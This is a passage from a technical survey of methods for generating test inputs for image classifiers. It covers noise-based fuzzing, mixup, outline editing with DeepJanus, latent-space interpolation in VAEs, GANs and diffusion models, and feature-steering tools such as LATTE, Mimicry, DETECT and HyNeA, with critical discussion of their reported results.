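where the $n_i$ are the outputs of selected neurons. By default, it uses four rival classes and ten neurons. It adds faint noise along the gradient and stops when the answer changes. An intermediate image can become the starting point for further changes only if it activates enough new neurons and its distance from the original seed is below 0.02. Finished failures can lie beyond this limit, but they were still close to their seeds. For one MNIST network, the average distance was 0.28, compared with 8.26 for DeepXplore's images.

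Guo and colleagues checked all 366 failures that DLFuzz produced in their experiments and found none in which the object's identity had changed. This is good evidence that DLFuzz preserves labels, though it comes from the tool's developers. However, the noise does not correspond to a feature such as slant or size, so a tester learns that the model is unstable near this seed but not which kinds of handwriting will cause failures.

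Both searches stay near their seeds because they take local steps and stop when the model's answer first changes. DLFuzz also limits the distance from the seed. Staying close helps preserve the label but leaves much of the domain untested. Riccio and Tonella point out that such tools may explore only the regions they can reach from their seeds. For example, if no seed is a seven with a crossbar through the stem, the tools are unlikely to produce one.

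### Averages of two examples

Averaging lets a tester travel all the way from one example to another. Its best-known form is mixup, a training method that Zhang, Cisse and colleagues presented in *mixup* (2017). It takes two examples at random and mixes both the inputs and the labels:

$$x'=a\,x_1+(1-a)\,x_2,\qquad y'=a\,y_1+(1-a)\,y_2.$$

Each label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. With $a=0.7$, a mixture of a seven and a one gets the label "70% seven, 30% one". The weight $a$ comes from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to $\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$ every weight is equally likely, while a small $\alpha$ makes most weights close to 0 or 1, so one image dominates. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.4 improved accuracy and large values led to underfitting.

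Most pixel averages of two digits leave the data manifold. For example, two 1s might each be a vertical stroke three pixels wide, one in columns 10 to 12 and the other in columns 16 to 18. A stroke moved gradually from one position to the other would pass through columns 13 to 15, but the average is blank there. It has both original strokes at half brightness, about 128 instead of 255. MNIST strokes are bright in the middle and grey mainly at the edges, so the average resembles nothing in the dataset. It stays close to the manifold only if the two digits nearly coincide.

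Sometimes the two faint shapes combine into a third digit. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, show a half-and-half mixture of a 1 and a 5 that looks like an 8. They use the term manifold intrusion for a mixed input that coincides with a real example but has a different label. Their proof that this creates a contradiction assumes that every point on the manifold has exactly one class, so its label contains a single 1. A mixture of two classes with $0<a<1$ has a label with two non-zero entries. If the mixture falls on the manifold, this label contradicts the single-class label of the real example.

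By this definition, a mixture that coincides with a real 1 would also be an intrusion, because its label would still be partly "five". *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) uses the term more narrowly, for mixtures that coincide with a class other than the two in the mix. The narrower case is more dangerous for a tester. Zhang and colleagues examined how classifiers behave between training examples and counted an answer as a miss if it was neither of the two original classes. That is a natural oracle for mixed inputs, but in the example above it would record "8" as an error even though a person would also answer "8". *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) observes that mixed examples can also contradict each other, as when two different pairs produce the same image with different labels.

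A tester can still use averages to see how a model's confidence moves between two examples, even where the mixture has no right answer.

### Editing strokes and roads

The average of two 1s fails because pixels don't describe where a stroke is. If the tester has a description that does, moving the stroke is easy. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, present DeepJanus, a tool that edits such descriptions. For a digit, a tracing program first converts the pixels into an outline made of Bézier curves. A cubic Bézier curve has two end points, $P_0$ and $P_1$, and two control points, $C_1$ and $C_2$, that pull it into shape:

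$$B(t)=(1-t)^3P_0+3(1-t)^2t\,C_1+3(1-t)t^2\,C_2+t^3P_1,\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

If DeepJanus moves $C_1$ by a distance $d$, the point at $t=\tfrac12$ moves by $\tfrac38d$, the ends stay in place and the curve remains smooth. The tool then draws the new outline as a 28 by 28 image. The strokes stay clean and the background stays black, unlike in an image with added noise.

DeepJanus searches for pairs of similar inputs, one that the model handles correctly and one that it doesn't. It begins with two copies of a correctly handled seed and changes one. In each round, it moves a randomly chosen point in one member of the pair. To measure how close a digit is to failure, it takes the model's confidence in the seed's class and subtracts the highest confidence in any other class. This margin is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one, so the boundary lies between two members whose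 margins have opposite signs. The search also favours pairs whose members are close together and that differ from pairs already found. It therefore spreads out along the boundary, whereas DLFuzz stays near individual seeds.

The same method works for roads in a driving simulator. The description is a list of points that a smooth curve passes through, and DeepJanus moves these points. It rejects roads that cross themselves or leave a fixed area. A failure means the simulated car leaves its lane. Since the description contains the exact shape of the road, Riccio and Tonella could check validity by measuring that shape. American design guidelines require a curve radius of at least 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 miles per hour.

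They compared two driving networks, one trained on a single wavy road and the other on 30 additional, varied roads. The first network failed on 229 roads at the boundary, and 56 of these met the guideline. The second, better network failed on 142. Only one of these met the guideline, by less than half a foot, so almost all of its failures were on roads that should not be built.

The results for digits were less reassuring. People read 69 of 90 images misclassified by the better of two classifiers, which had a test accuracy of 99.11%, as the seed's digit. For the other classifier, with a test accuracy of 84.34%, they did so for 82 of 90. These figures probably overstate the number of usable failures, since the participants had to choose a digit and were often unsure. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average confidence was only 0.46 for the 69 images, compared with 1.52 for the 82. Even so, the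 more accurate classifier still failed on some images that people could read.

Exact control over an input depends on a good description of it. In their later study, Riccio and Tonella applied the outline method to coloured photographs of house numbers. It kept the contours but produced black-and-white pictures that were very different from the originals. They found no workable description for the varied objects in ImageNet. A simulator can set the position of a lamp or a car exactly, but someone first has to build the scene, and the simulated pictures may not look like those from a real camera.

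### What direct editing offers, and where it stops

A failure is easier to interpret when the tester knows what changed. If a model recognises a seven rotated by 30 degrees but misses it at 40, the writer, background and stroke thickness don't explain the difference, because they are the same in both images. Nor is there a generator that could have blurred a stroke or left out a kind of handwriting. The editing program can still introduce side effects. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so their noisy images also contain slight compression errors. A tester can examine such effects separately by saving unedited images in the same way.

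Simple edits also need little compute, since they take a few operations per pixel and no training. Running the model then takes the most compute. Saxena and colleagues used only 869 MMBench questions, a fifth of the total, to keep the work manageable. With 133 altered settings and two baselines, they still needed 117,315 answers per model.

Other features can't be changed with a simple pixel formula. Making a face look thirty years older means changing its skin, hair and outline, in a different way for each person. Rotating a photograph only turns the picture in its own plane, whereas turning a head to the side reveals an ear that the camera never recorded, so rearranging the existing pixels can't produce it. Changing a wooden chair into a metal one requires reflections that fit the chair's shape and the lights in the room. To vary features like these in photographs, the tester needs something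 that has learned from many examples how the pixels change together.

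## Interpolating between latent vectors

A generator has learned such joint changes from its training images. A tester can use it to turn a seven gradually into a one through images that mostly look like single digits, but how well this works depends heavily on the path between the two digits' latent vectors.

### From two seeds to the point where the answer flips

Suppose a tester wants to know where a classifier's prediction changes from 7 to 1. The tester picks a real 7 and a real 1 that the model classifies correctly, and converts them into latent vectors $z_A$ and $z_B$. A VAE's encoder does this in a single run. With a plain GAN, the tester has to search for a vector whose generated image matches each real image, or start from two generated digits instead. With a diffusion model, the tester runs generation backwards, from the clean image to noise, which is called inversion.

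The tester then moves from $z_A$ to $z_B$ in, say, ten steps, decodes each point and runs the model on the resulting image. If the output changes from 7 to 1 between steps four and five (0.4 and 0.5 of the way), the tester can locate the change more precisely by bisection, which means testing the midpoint, keeping the half in which the output changes, and repeating. If the output is 7 at 0.45, 1 at 0.475 and 7 at 0.4625, the change lies between 0.4625 and 0.475. Ten queries narrow the interval by a factor of 1,024.

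Bisection finds only one flip, even if the answer goes from 7 to 9, back to 7 and then to 1. This is why the ten-step pass comes first, although it will still miss a change that reverses within a single step. Finally, people check whether the images near the flip are still clearly sevens.

Oring, Yakhini and Hel-Or (2020), in *Autoencoder Image Interpolation by Shaping the Latent Space*, set four conditions for an acceptable path. Its ends must reproduce the two seeds. The images in between must move steadily from one seed towards the other, without jumps, and each must be likely to belong to the domain. Bisection relies on steady movement, since a path that turns back towards the seven can cross the boundary several times. The other three conditions are just as easy to break.

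### Errors before the first step

If the tester encodes a seven and decodes it again without moving the vector, the result is not quite the same seven. A VAE may blur it or make its strokes thinner. Inverting a diffusion model introduces an error of its own, which Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, set out in their account of the method. To go backwards from an image $x_{t-1}$ to the slightly noisier $x_t$, the program should use the network's noise estimate for $x_t$. It doesn't have $x_t$ yet, so it uses the estimate for $x_{t-1}$ instead:

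$$x_t\approx\frac{x_{t-1}-b_t\,\epsilon(x_{t-1},t)}{a_t}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise estimate, and the noise schedule determines $a_t$ and $b_t$. The two estimates are nearly equal when the steps are small. With few, large steps, the errors add up and the decoded image drifts from the original.

A simple control is to decode both vectors unchanged and run the model on the results. If the model reads the original seven correctly but misreads its reconstruction, interpolation did not cause the error. The reconstruction is also a better baseline than the original for the other images on the path, because they all come from the same decoder.

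A latent vector can reproduce its photograph well and still give poor images when interpolated. In *Linear Combinations of Latents in Generative Models*, Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) inverted 200 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes and checked whether the resulting latent vectors looked like the random noise that the generator normally takes as input. They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the share of a vector's coordinates below each value with the share expected under a normal distribution. The largest difference between the two shares determines the p-value, the probability that genuine noise would differ by at least that much. Many vectors reproduced their photograph well but had extremely low p-values, and interpolating between them often gave poor images. Bodin and colleagues avoided many of these images by accepting only vectors with a small reconstruction error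 and a p-value above 0.001.

Screening seeds this way takes little compute, since it needs no further runs of the generator once the vectors exist. It may reject some usable seeds, because a network may still work with vectors that depart from normality enough to fail the test.

### The length of a latent vector

Even with perfect seeds, a straight line between them in a space with many coordinates can pass through regions where random latent vectors almost never fall. Take a generator whose latent vector has 512 independent standard normal coordinates. The square of each coordinate has mean 1 and variance 2, so the squared length of the vector has mean 512 and standard deviation $\sqrt{1024}=32$. The length is about $\sqrt{512}\approx22.6$, give or take 0.7. Probability density is highest at the origin, but there is so little volume near it that almost all random vectors lie in a thin shell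 about 22.6 away.

The midpoint of two independent vectors falls well inside this shell. Each of its coordinates is the average of two independent standard normal numbers and has variance ½, so the expected squared length is 256 and the length is about 16. This is more than nine standard deviations below the mean, and the generator will almost never have been trained on such a vector. A tenth of the way along the line from the seed, the length is already down to 20.5, about three standard deviations below the mean.

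White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, described this effect for 100 coordinates, where the length falls from 10 to about 7, and proposed following an arc instead of a straight line. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, spherical interpolation gives

$$z_t=\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_A+\frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_B.$$

Two independent vectors with 512 coordinates are almost perpendicular, with an angle that is typically within two or three degrees of 90. At the midpoint of the arc, both vectors therefore have a weight of about $\sin45°/\sin90°\approx0.707$, instead of the 0.5 used on the straight line. This makes the result 1.414 times as long as the straight-line midpoint and restores its length to 22.6. White showed pairs of image series with the same end points, and only the straight-line series had weak images in the middle.

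Spherical interpolation joins two vectors at a time, and its formula assumes that the latent distribution is centred on zero. Bodin and colleagues derived a correction for any number of seeds and any mean. Let $y$ be the sum of the seeds multiplied by weights $w_k$, let $A$ be the sum of the weights, and let $B$ be the sum of their squares. If the seeds are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then $y$ has mean $A\mu$ and covariance $B\Sigma$. The corrected vector

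$$z=\left(1-\frac{A}{\sqrt B}\right)\mu+\frac{y}{\sqrt B}$$

has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ again, as the generator expects. For the midpoint, both weights are ½, so $A=1$ and $B=½$. With a mean of zero, the formula divides $y$ by 0.707, and the length rises from 16 to 22.6. If every coordinate had mean 3, this division alone would raise the mean to 4.24, and the first term would subtract the surplus of 1.24.

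The correction assumes that the two vectors are independent, but in a VAE the vectors for two sevens probably resemble each other, because both encode whatever makes a digit a seven. If their coordinates have a correlation of 0.5, the straight-line midpoint has a length of about 19.6, and the correction stretches it to 27.7, well past the right length of 22.6. Spherical interpolation gives the right length because it uses the actual angle between the vectors, here 60 degrees. Measuring the angle between two encoded seeds first therefore helps in choosing a formula.

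Bodin and colleagues compared the methods on 1,250 pairs of inverted photographs, with both photographs in a pair taken from the same ImageNet class. They used a pre-trained classifier to check whether the interpolated images still belonged to that class. They also measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the features a recognition network extracts from them. Lower values mean the sets are more alike.

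| Path | Images in the right class | FID | Time per path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.9% | 199 | 0.006 s |
| Spherical | 64.6% | 42.6 | 0.009 s |
| Search for vectors of likely length | 62.1% | 46.0 | 30 s |
| Bodin and colleagues' correction | 67.4% | 38.9 | 0.006 s |

The choice between a straight line and an arc matters far more than the choice among the other methods. Even with the correction, the classifier put about a third of the images outside the class that both seeds shared. Some of these images may have changed class, and the classifier may have been wrong about others. Bodin and colleagues relied on the classifier to judge the images, but when the classifier is what's being tested, a person has to look at them.

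### Right length, wrong picture

A vector whose 512 coordinates all equal 1 has a length of about 22.6, which is typical of random normal noise, but its values are not distributed like noise. About 84% of values from a standard normal distribution fall below 1, and none of this vector's do, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov difference is 0.84. For 512 random draws, that difference exceeds 0.06 only about one time in twenty. Bodin and colleagues gave constant vectors of the most likely length to two image generators, and neither produced a realistic picture.

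Interpolating between good seeds doesn't produce anything so extreme, and correcting the length of the averaged vectors accounts for most of the improvement. When Bodin and colleagues averaged groups of 3 to 25 latent vectors, the classifier recognised the class in 0.3% of the resulting images. Rescaling the averages to the most likely length raised this to 44.6%, and the full correction raised it to 46.3%.

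A latent vector can pass every statistical test and still decode to something that isn't a digit, because of how the generator maps vectors to images. Brown and colleagues proved that if the real data come in separate pieces, a continuous generator has to put some images in the gaps between them. Petzka, Kronvall and Sminchisescu (2022), in *Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks*, show that a generator can produce outputs outside the data even when the data form one piece. They trained a GAN on points along a Swiss roll, a flat spiral with empty space between its windings, and decoded a 64-by-64 grid of latent points. Most of the outputs landed on the spiral, but a few fell in the empty space.

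Those few points are easy to overlook because the generator maps a thin strip of latent space across the whole gap, and a random vector seldom lands in that strip. A tester who judges the generator by random samples will find it nearly perfect. But a path from one winding to the next, or from one class to another, can cross the strip. White calls such regions dead zones and warns that using only likely vectors doesn't always avoid them.

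Interpolation can also fail when the latent vectors have no gaps between them but lie on a curved surface. Oring and colleagues rendered 576 pictures of a vertical pole and its shadow under a moving light. Only the light's height and compass direction varied, so the pictures form a two-dimensional surface. An ordinary autoencoder mapped this surface to a bent, folded sheet in latent space. A straight line between two points on the sheet passed through regions outside it, where the decoder had not been trained, and the decoded images had visibly flawed shadows.

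Oring and colleagues think the penalty in a VAE can make this worse. The penalty helps when the data fall into separate classes, such as digits, but when the data vary continuously, it crumples the sheet they form in latent space into a tight ball. A VAE that gives smooth paths between a seven and a one may therefore do badly at interpolating between images that differ in the direction of a shadow or the angle of a head.

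Training the autoencoder differently can improve the in-between images, which are decoded from points between two latent vectors. A discriminator compares these images with real ones, and another loss term penalizes the autoencoder when encoding an in-between image doesn't return the latent vector it came from. A tester who can't retrain the autoencoder can still encode each in-between image and compare the result with the original vector. If the two are far apart, the path has probably left the region where the encoder and decoder agree.

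For some features, such as viewing angle, a few datasets include real in-between images, so the accuracy of an interpolation can be measured directly. Oring and colleagues used photographs of objects on a turntable, taken every 5 degrees, and interpolated between views 80 degrees apart. They compared each interpolated image with the photograph from that angle, and their autoencoder had a lower average error than three others.

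### Shortest paths under a learned distance

If the images form a curved surface, the path should follow the surface. One way to find such a path is to measure how much each latent step changes the decoded image, then look for the route with the smallest total change. Used alone, this method can make the path worse. On the Swiss roll, the shortest route often cuts across the gap. For faces, Petzka and colleagues found that the shortest paths changed smoothly but passed through blurry images. They explain that the most direct route in data space averages the two images pixel by pixel, and the shortest path stays as close to that route as the generator allows.

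They therefore made unrealistic images expensive. If $G$ is the generator and $D$ the discriminator's estimate that an image is real, their program adjusts the points $z_i$ to minimise

$$\sum_i\left(\lVert G(z_i)-G(z_{i-1})\rVert+\frac{\lambda}{D(G(z_i))+\varepsilon}\right)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The resulting paths stayed on the Swiss roll, and on MNIST they switched quickly from one digit to the next.

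The discriminator was less reliable for faces. Tiny movements in latent space changed its score by much of the full range without visibly changing the picture. When Petzka and colleagues retrained only the discriminator, it began to score brightly lit images higher, and the paths drifted towards white people and then towards extremely bright images. A tester who used such paths to probe a face-recognition system would have unintentionally under-represented darker faces.

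Diffusion models have no discriminator, but Saito and Matsubara found a substitute in the network itself. Apart from a known factor, its noise estimate is the score, which gives the direction in which a small change would make a noisy image more probable. Near the data manifold, the score points towards the surface. It hardly changes as one moves along the surface, but it changes sharply as one moves off it. Saito and Matsubara therefore define the squared length of a small step $v$ as $\lVert Jv\rVert^2$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the score $s$ responds to changes in the noisy image. The shortest path is then the one that minimises

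$$\sum_i\lVert s(x_{i+1})-s(x_i)\rVert^2.$$

The program inverts both seeds part of the way to pure noise, joins them by spherical interpolation, and adjusts the nine intermediate points 500 times to reduce this sum. It then removes the noise from each point. In one series made without noise, a second face appeared behind the first and merged with it. With the maximum amount of noise, the surface disappears in the noise and the transitions are no longer smooth.

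In a toy experiment with data along a C-shaped curve, Saito and Matsubara measured how much the probability density varied along paths between 50 pairs of points. The standard deviation was 0.161 for straight lines, 0.083 for spherical interpolation and 0.070 for their own method. An earlier method that looks for regions of high density scored 0.107, because its paths go towards the most common data before returning to the second point. With photographs, that method tends to smooth away detail. It is also a poor choice for corner cases, since a path between two unusual seeds would pass through ordinary images, while a path of even density is more likely to stay among unusual ones.

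The gains on photographs were smaller than the theory might suggest. Between pairs of animal faces, the FID was 21.0 for the new paths, 25.8 for the density-based ones and 26.1 for spherical interpolation. On a set that includes pairs such as a lion and a tiger, the values were 36.0, 38.1 and 49.0. The animal faces were an easy case because Saito and Matsubara paired only similar pictures, dogs with dogs and cats with cats. They report that their quality scores tended to improve at low noise levels, even where the images looked worse. They did not compare their method with Bodin and colleagues' correction.

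They could test this more firmly on video, by interpolating between the first and third of three consecutive frames and comparing the result with the real second frame. On natural scenes, their method had a mean squared error of 0.0088, compared with 0.0154 for spherical interpolation. But their method also tunes the text prompt to each pair of images. Spherical interpolation with the same tuning reached 0.0099, so the tuning accounts for most of the improvement. The same was true of the other two video collections.

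The new paths are also slow to compute. One pair of images took 393 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with 217 for the density-based method. At that rate, a thousand pairs would take 109 hours. Tauberschmidt, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *Walking the Score Manifold*, reduce the cost per path by training another network in advance to predict how it should bend:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1+t(1-t)\,\varphi(x_0,x_1,t).$$

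The factor $t(1-t)$ is zero at both ends, so the correction $\varphi$ can't move the seeds. Tauberschmidt and colleagues use the paths to generate video and scientific simulations at moments between the recorded ones, with a distance measure taken from Saito and Matsubara. Such a network would be worth training only if a tester had many pairs to interpolate, and it could bend the path wrongly for seeds unlike those in its training data.

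Spherical interpolation is the sensible default, since people have to check the images anyway. The slower methods make more sense for a few important pairs whose in-between images keep turning out invalid.

### Stepping towards another class

LATTE, the boundary search by Duan and colleagues that produced more disagreements than CIT4DNN, uses interpolation as an automatic test. It makes one image for each pair of a seed and an example of another class. In the main experiments, this image lies three tenths of the way along the straight line between them. LATTE checks only whether the model's answer has changed for that image, without looking for the exact point where it flips.

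LATTE's generator is a vector-quantised VAE. The encoder turns an image into a grid of short vectors, roughly one for each patch. The model then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list of 512 codes, and the decoder draws the image from these codes. LATTE also replaces the moved vectors with their nearest codes, so the calculation of lengths for normal distributions doesn't apply to it.

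Duan and colleagues compared LATTE with Sinvad and Mimicry (Weißl and colleagues, 2025). Mimicry also works in latent space, but it repeatedly refines each image based on the outputs of the model under test. All three tools started from 100 correctly classified seed images. Drift is the distance between the seed and the new image, measured with DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. A drift of 0 means that DINOv2's vectors for the two images point in the same direction.

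| Tool | Changed answers, MNIST (LeNet-4) | Drift, MNIST | Changed answers, ImageNet (ResNet50) | Drift, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinvad | 322 | 0.135 | 815 | 0.093 |
| Mimicry | 2,451 | 0.159 | 5,429 | 0.114 |
| LATTE | 2,982 | 0.112 | 6,284 | 0.066 |

Across the six models in the study, LATTE changed between 9% and 29% more answers than Mimicry and took about a quarter as long. It also changed the answer at least once for every seed, although Duan and colleagues note that this is not hard with so many attempts per seed.

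The description of the experiment doesn't make clear whether the counts are out of 10,000 images in total or 10,000 for each of the 100 seeds, so the 2,982 changed answers could be a rate of 30% or 0.3%. For LeNet-5, another digit classifier, the main comparison gives 2,875 changed answers, but a separate experiment on step size gives more than 4,300 for what appears to be the same setting.

Duan and colleagues count changed answers as instability rather than definite errors, and acknowledge that some may occur where the right answer is ambiguous. They rely on the latent space and the low drift to keep out invalid images, so the number of changed answers that are usable failures depends on how well these two safeguards work.

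The LATTE paper claims that snapping and decoding put every image back on the learned data manifold and so keep it plausible. Snapping ensures that each code is one the decoder was trained on, but not that the codes fit together. If the grid had 7 by 7 cells, 512 codes would allow $512^{49}$ combinations, and almost none of them would decode to an image of a digit. People who generate new images with this kind of model usually train a second network to learn which codes occur together. LATTE has no such network and snaps each cell without regard to its neighbours.

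Suppose that codes are single numbers and that, in one cell, the seed has code 0 and the other example has code 1. Three tenths of the way between them is 0.3. If the list contains no code closer to 0.3 than 0 is, the cell keeps the seed's code. If the list contains 0.25, the cell takes that code, although neither image had it. Real encoder outputs don't match the codes exactly, so the results are less regular in practice, but the new image can still combine patches of the seed with patches from neither image. A stroke that crosses several cells may break or join another stroke.

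Duan and colleagues' results are also evidence against a guarantee. Halfway along, the drift on MNIST reached about 0.29, even though LATTE had snapped those images too, and they warn that too much drift may reduce validity. Vector-quantised models did score better for realism on average than an ordinary VAE, which is a good reason to prefer them. But an average is weak evidence about the particular images on which the model changed its answer.

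Low drift is weak evidence that the label is still correct. Closing the small gap that separates a 5 from a 6 changes few pixels, and DINOv2 is a general-purpose image model that wasn't trained specifically to tell digits apart. We can't tell whether 0.112 is a small distance without knowing the DINOv2 distance between a real 5 and a real 6.

On MNIST, the classifier was also less certain about LATTE's images than about those from the other tools. Duan and colleagues see this as support for their design, which targets regions where the model's decisions are unstable. But even a good classifier should be uncertain about a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, and they report no human labels that could separate such digits from clear ones. LATTE's lead over Mimicry on LeNet-4 would disappear if LATTE's images kept their labels only 82% as often as Mimicry's. LATTE's lower drift suggests that its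 images keep their labels more often than Mimicry's, but confirming this would require people to label a sample from both tools.

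## Steering a generator towards a chosen feature

Interpolating between a thick upright seven and a thin slanted seven changes stroke thickness and slant together, along with anything else that differs between the two images. If the model under test gives a wrong answer somewhere on the path, the tester can't tell which change caused it. To find out, the tester has to move the latent vector so that one feature changes and the others stay the same.

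### A direction found from labelled examples

The simplest method needs two groups of images, one with the feature and one without it. The tester encodes all of them, averages the latent vectors in each group and subtracts one average from the other. Adding a multiple of the result to a seed's latent vector should then add the feature to the seed:

$$d=\bar z_{\text{with}}-\bar z_{\text{without}},\qquad z'=z+a\,d.$$

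The number $a$ works like the severity setting of a direct edit, so the tester can raise it in steps and watch for when the model's answers go wrong. A plain GAN has no encoder, so the tester generates random images, whose latent vectors are known, and labels them.

The subtraction cancels only the features that are equally common in both groups. Suppose a tester wants a direction for age and sorts faces into older and younger people. Half of the older people wear glasses, but only a tenth of the younger ones do. If glasses correspond to a fixed shift in latent space, the older group's average contains 0.5 of that shift and the younger group's contains 0.1. The age direction therefore includes 0.4 of the shift, and moving a young face 2.5 steps along it adds a complete pair of glasses. If a face-recognition model fails on the result, the cause may be the glasses and not the wrinkles. Features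 are entangled when one latent change alters several of them like this.

One remedy is to choose the sample so that glasses are equally common in both groups. Another is to find a direction for glasses in the same way, scale it to length 1, call it $g$, and subtract the part of $d$ that points along it:

$$d'=d-(d\cdot g)\,g.$$

This works well only if $g$ stands for glasses alone. In an unbalanced sample, people with glasses are also older on average, so $g$ contains some age, and the subtraction can overshoot and take glasses off. Balancing the sample is safer. Either way, the tester can only correct for features that someone has labelled. The same direction can also affect faces differently, adding only wrinkles to one but turning another's hair grey, so the tester should measure the other features in the decoded images too.

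### Mixing the layers of a StyleGAN

Some generators let a tester intervene in more places. A StyleGAN first uses a small network to turn the random vector $z$ into a second latent vector $w$. Each layer of the network that produces the image then receives its own copy of $w$. These layers work from coarse to fine detail, and a tester can give different vectors to different layers.

In StyleGAN2, according to Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, the first three layers tend to control overall shape and perspective, the next four texture and finer structure, and the last ones mostly colour. Their tool, Mimicry, combines a seed's vector $w_0$ with a vector $w_g$ from another class, using a separate weight $\kappa_i$ for each layer:

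$$w'_i=\kappa_i\,w_{0,i}+(1-\kappa_i)\,w_{g,i}.$$

If the seed is a blue car and the other image is a white truck, weights of 1 in the first seven layers and 0 in the rest should give a car with the truck's colours. Ordinary interpolation is the special case where all the weights are equal.

Mimicry finds the weights automatically. It generates an example of the class that the model under test ranks second most likely for the seed, then searches for weights that make the model equally confident in both classes. The search can run the model up to 15,000 times for one image. On FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Mimicry's results were significantly closer to equal confidence than SINVAD's. On MNIST, the difference was not significant, and Mimicry took about 79 seconds, compared with about 3 for SINVAD.

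Weißl and colleagues also asked people which classes they recognised in ten images per tool and dataset, with about 20 usable respondents for each dataset. On MNIST, people recognised some digit in 96.5% of cases, but the seed's digit in only 46.0% and the other class in 42.2%. One would expect an even split from a search for equal confidence, since a digit halfway between a 5 and a 6 should divide people as well as models. The split also makes the seed's label a poor oracle for these images. On ImageNet, people recognised a class in 71.1% of cases and the seed's class in 18.8%, so mixing the layers of two kinds of animal can evidently produce an image that people recognise as neither.

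The leakage occurs because each layer carries many features. Changing a coarse layer, for example, can alter both an object's shape and the angle of view. Slant and stroke thickness are both aspects of shape, so a tester will probably not find a layer that controls only one of them.

### One style channel at a time

Each StyleGAN layer converts its copy of $w$ into a list of numbers, called style channels, and uses them to strengthen or weaken the patterns it produces. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, used a generator with 9,088 style channels in total. Some correspond to features a person can name, such as glasses or eyebrows. Chen and colleagues cite disentanglement scores of 0.75 for the channels and 0.54 for $w$, where a higher score means that features are better separated.

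The tool DETECT edits one channel of the generator at a time. It generates a random face and computes how sensitive the model's score for the class in question is to a small change in each channel. It keeps the most influential channels, at most 15 from each coarse or middle layer and 5 from each fine layer. It then moves each one by a fixed amount in the direction that should lower the score. If the score changes by more than 40%, DETECT uses a vision-language model to check whether the edit changed the feature that the task is about, giving it the original face, the edited face and a map of their differences. The result for each channel is decided by majority vote over several faces.

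The procedure includes a way to determine the right answer for each edited image. When the task is to detect glasses and an edit changes only the eyebrows, the right answer stays the same and the model's score should barely change. A large change means that the model relies on an irrelevant feature. When the edit changes the glasses, the right answer may change too. DETECT then searches for the smallest edit that flips the model's answer, and the vision-language model relabels the image.

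Chen and colleagues tested two glasses detectors with nearly the same accuracy, a convolutional network (99.70%) and a vision transformer (99.17%). After excluding channels that mattered for only one face, they found that 329 of the 415 edits that strongly affected the convolutional network concerned the glasses, compared with 55 of 168 for the transformer. The transformer reacted more to face width and lighting, and the convolutional network to eyebrow height, clothing and the style of the frames. A test set would not have revealed these differences. However, most of these edits have not been shown to cause errors, because a score can fall by 40% without the answer becoming wrong.

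A single channel may not isolate a single feature. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an edit to the glasses can also change the nearby shading or the shape of the eyebrows, but they count it as an edit to the glasses and ignore the side effect. This is risky here because eyebrow height was one of the irrelevant features that influenced the convolutional network. If the same channel adds glasses and raises the eyebrows, the tester can't be sure which change affected the score.

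The channel counts suggest more leakage than this. For the transformer, the study lists 39 channels as relevant and 56 as irrelevant but selected only 60 in total, so at least 35 seem to appear on both lists. Most likely, the same channel changed the glasses on some faces and something else on others. For the convolutional network, the overlap is at least 10 of 94 channels.

Small edits are also fast to find. On the glasses task, a simplified DETECT without the relevance check took 1.3 seconds per image, compared with 97 seconds for Mimicry. Its edited faces were structurally closer to the originals (0.73 against 0.42, where 1 means identical). But in a test with a car detector, Mimicry came closer to the decision boundary. Chen and colleagues think this was because the detector was robust enough to require coarser changes.

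### Repainting part of a picture

Changing even a single channel can affect any pixel in the image. To confine the change to one place, a tester can mask that region and have a diffusion model fill it in from a written prompt, a technique called inpainting. For example, the tester might mask the surface of a road and ask for snow. The test generator GenFuzzer works this way.

An inpainting model generates new content to match the surrounding pixels, whereas a pasted object keeps its own lighting and edges. The method's main advantage is that nothing outside the mask changes if the program copies the original pixels back there. But if the mask is too tight, a new pedestrian's shadow, which should fall across the road, stops at the mask's edge.

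The tester has much less control inside the mask. A prompt for snow doesn't specify the lane markings, so the model may cover, move or omit them. If a driving system then drifts out of its lane, the snow may not be the reason. A useful control picture is one where the same region is repainted with a prompt that describes what was already there. Errors on the control picture come from the repainting, not the requested feature.

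### Adapting a diffusion model to the test goal

A tester may care less about which feature changes than about which mistake the model makes. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, present a tool called HyNeA that steers the generator towards a chosen wrong answer. HyNeA first generates an image $x$ from noise and runs the model under test on it. It then attaches to the diffusion network a trainable copy of some of its parts, while the original network stays fixed. The connections from the copy start at zero, so at first it has no effect. The program adjusts the copy's weights to reduce

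$$\lVert x'-x\rVert+\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),t\big),$$

where $x'$ is the new image, $f$ is the model under test and $t$ is the answer that the tester wants to provoke. The first term measures how much the pixels have changed. The second, the cross-entropy, is large as long as the model considers $t$ unlikely. To find out how to change the weights, the program computes gradients backwards from the answer, through the model under test and through all the denoising steps. It stops when the answer changes, and it starts afresh for every image. No one has to collect labelled examples of the feature or of the failure.

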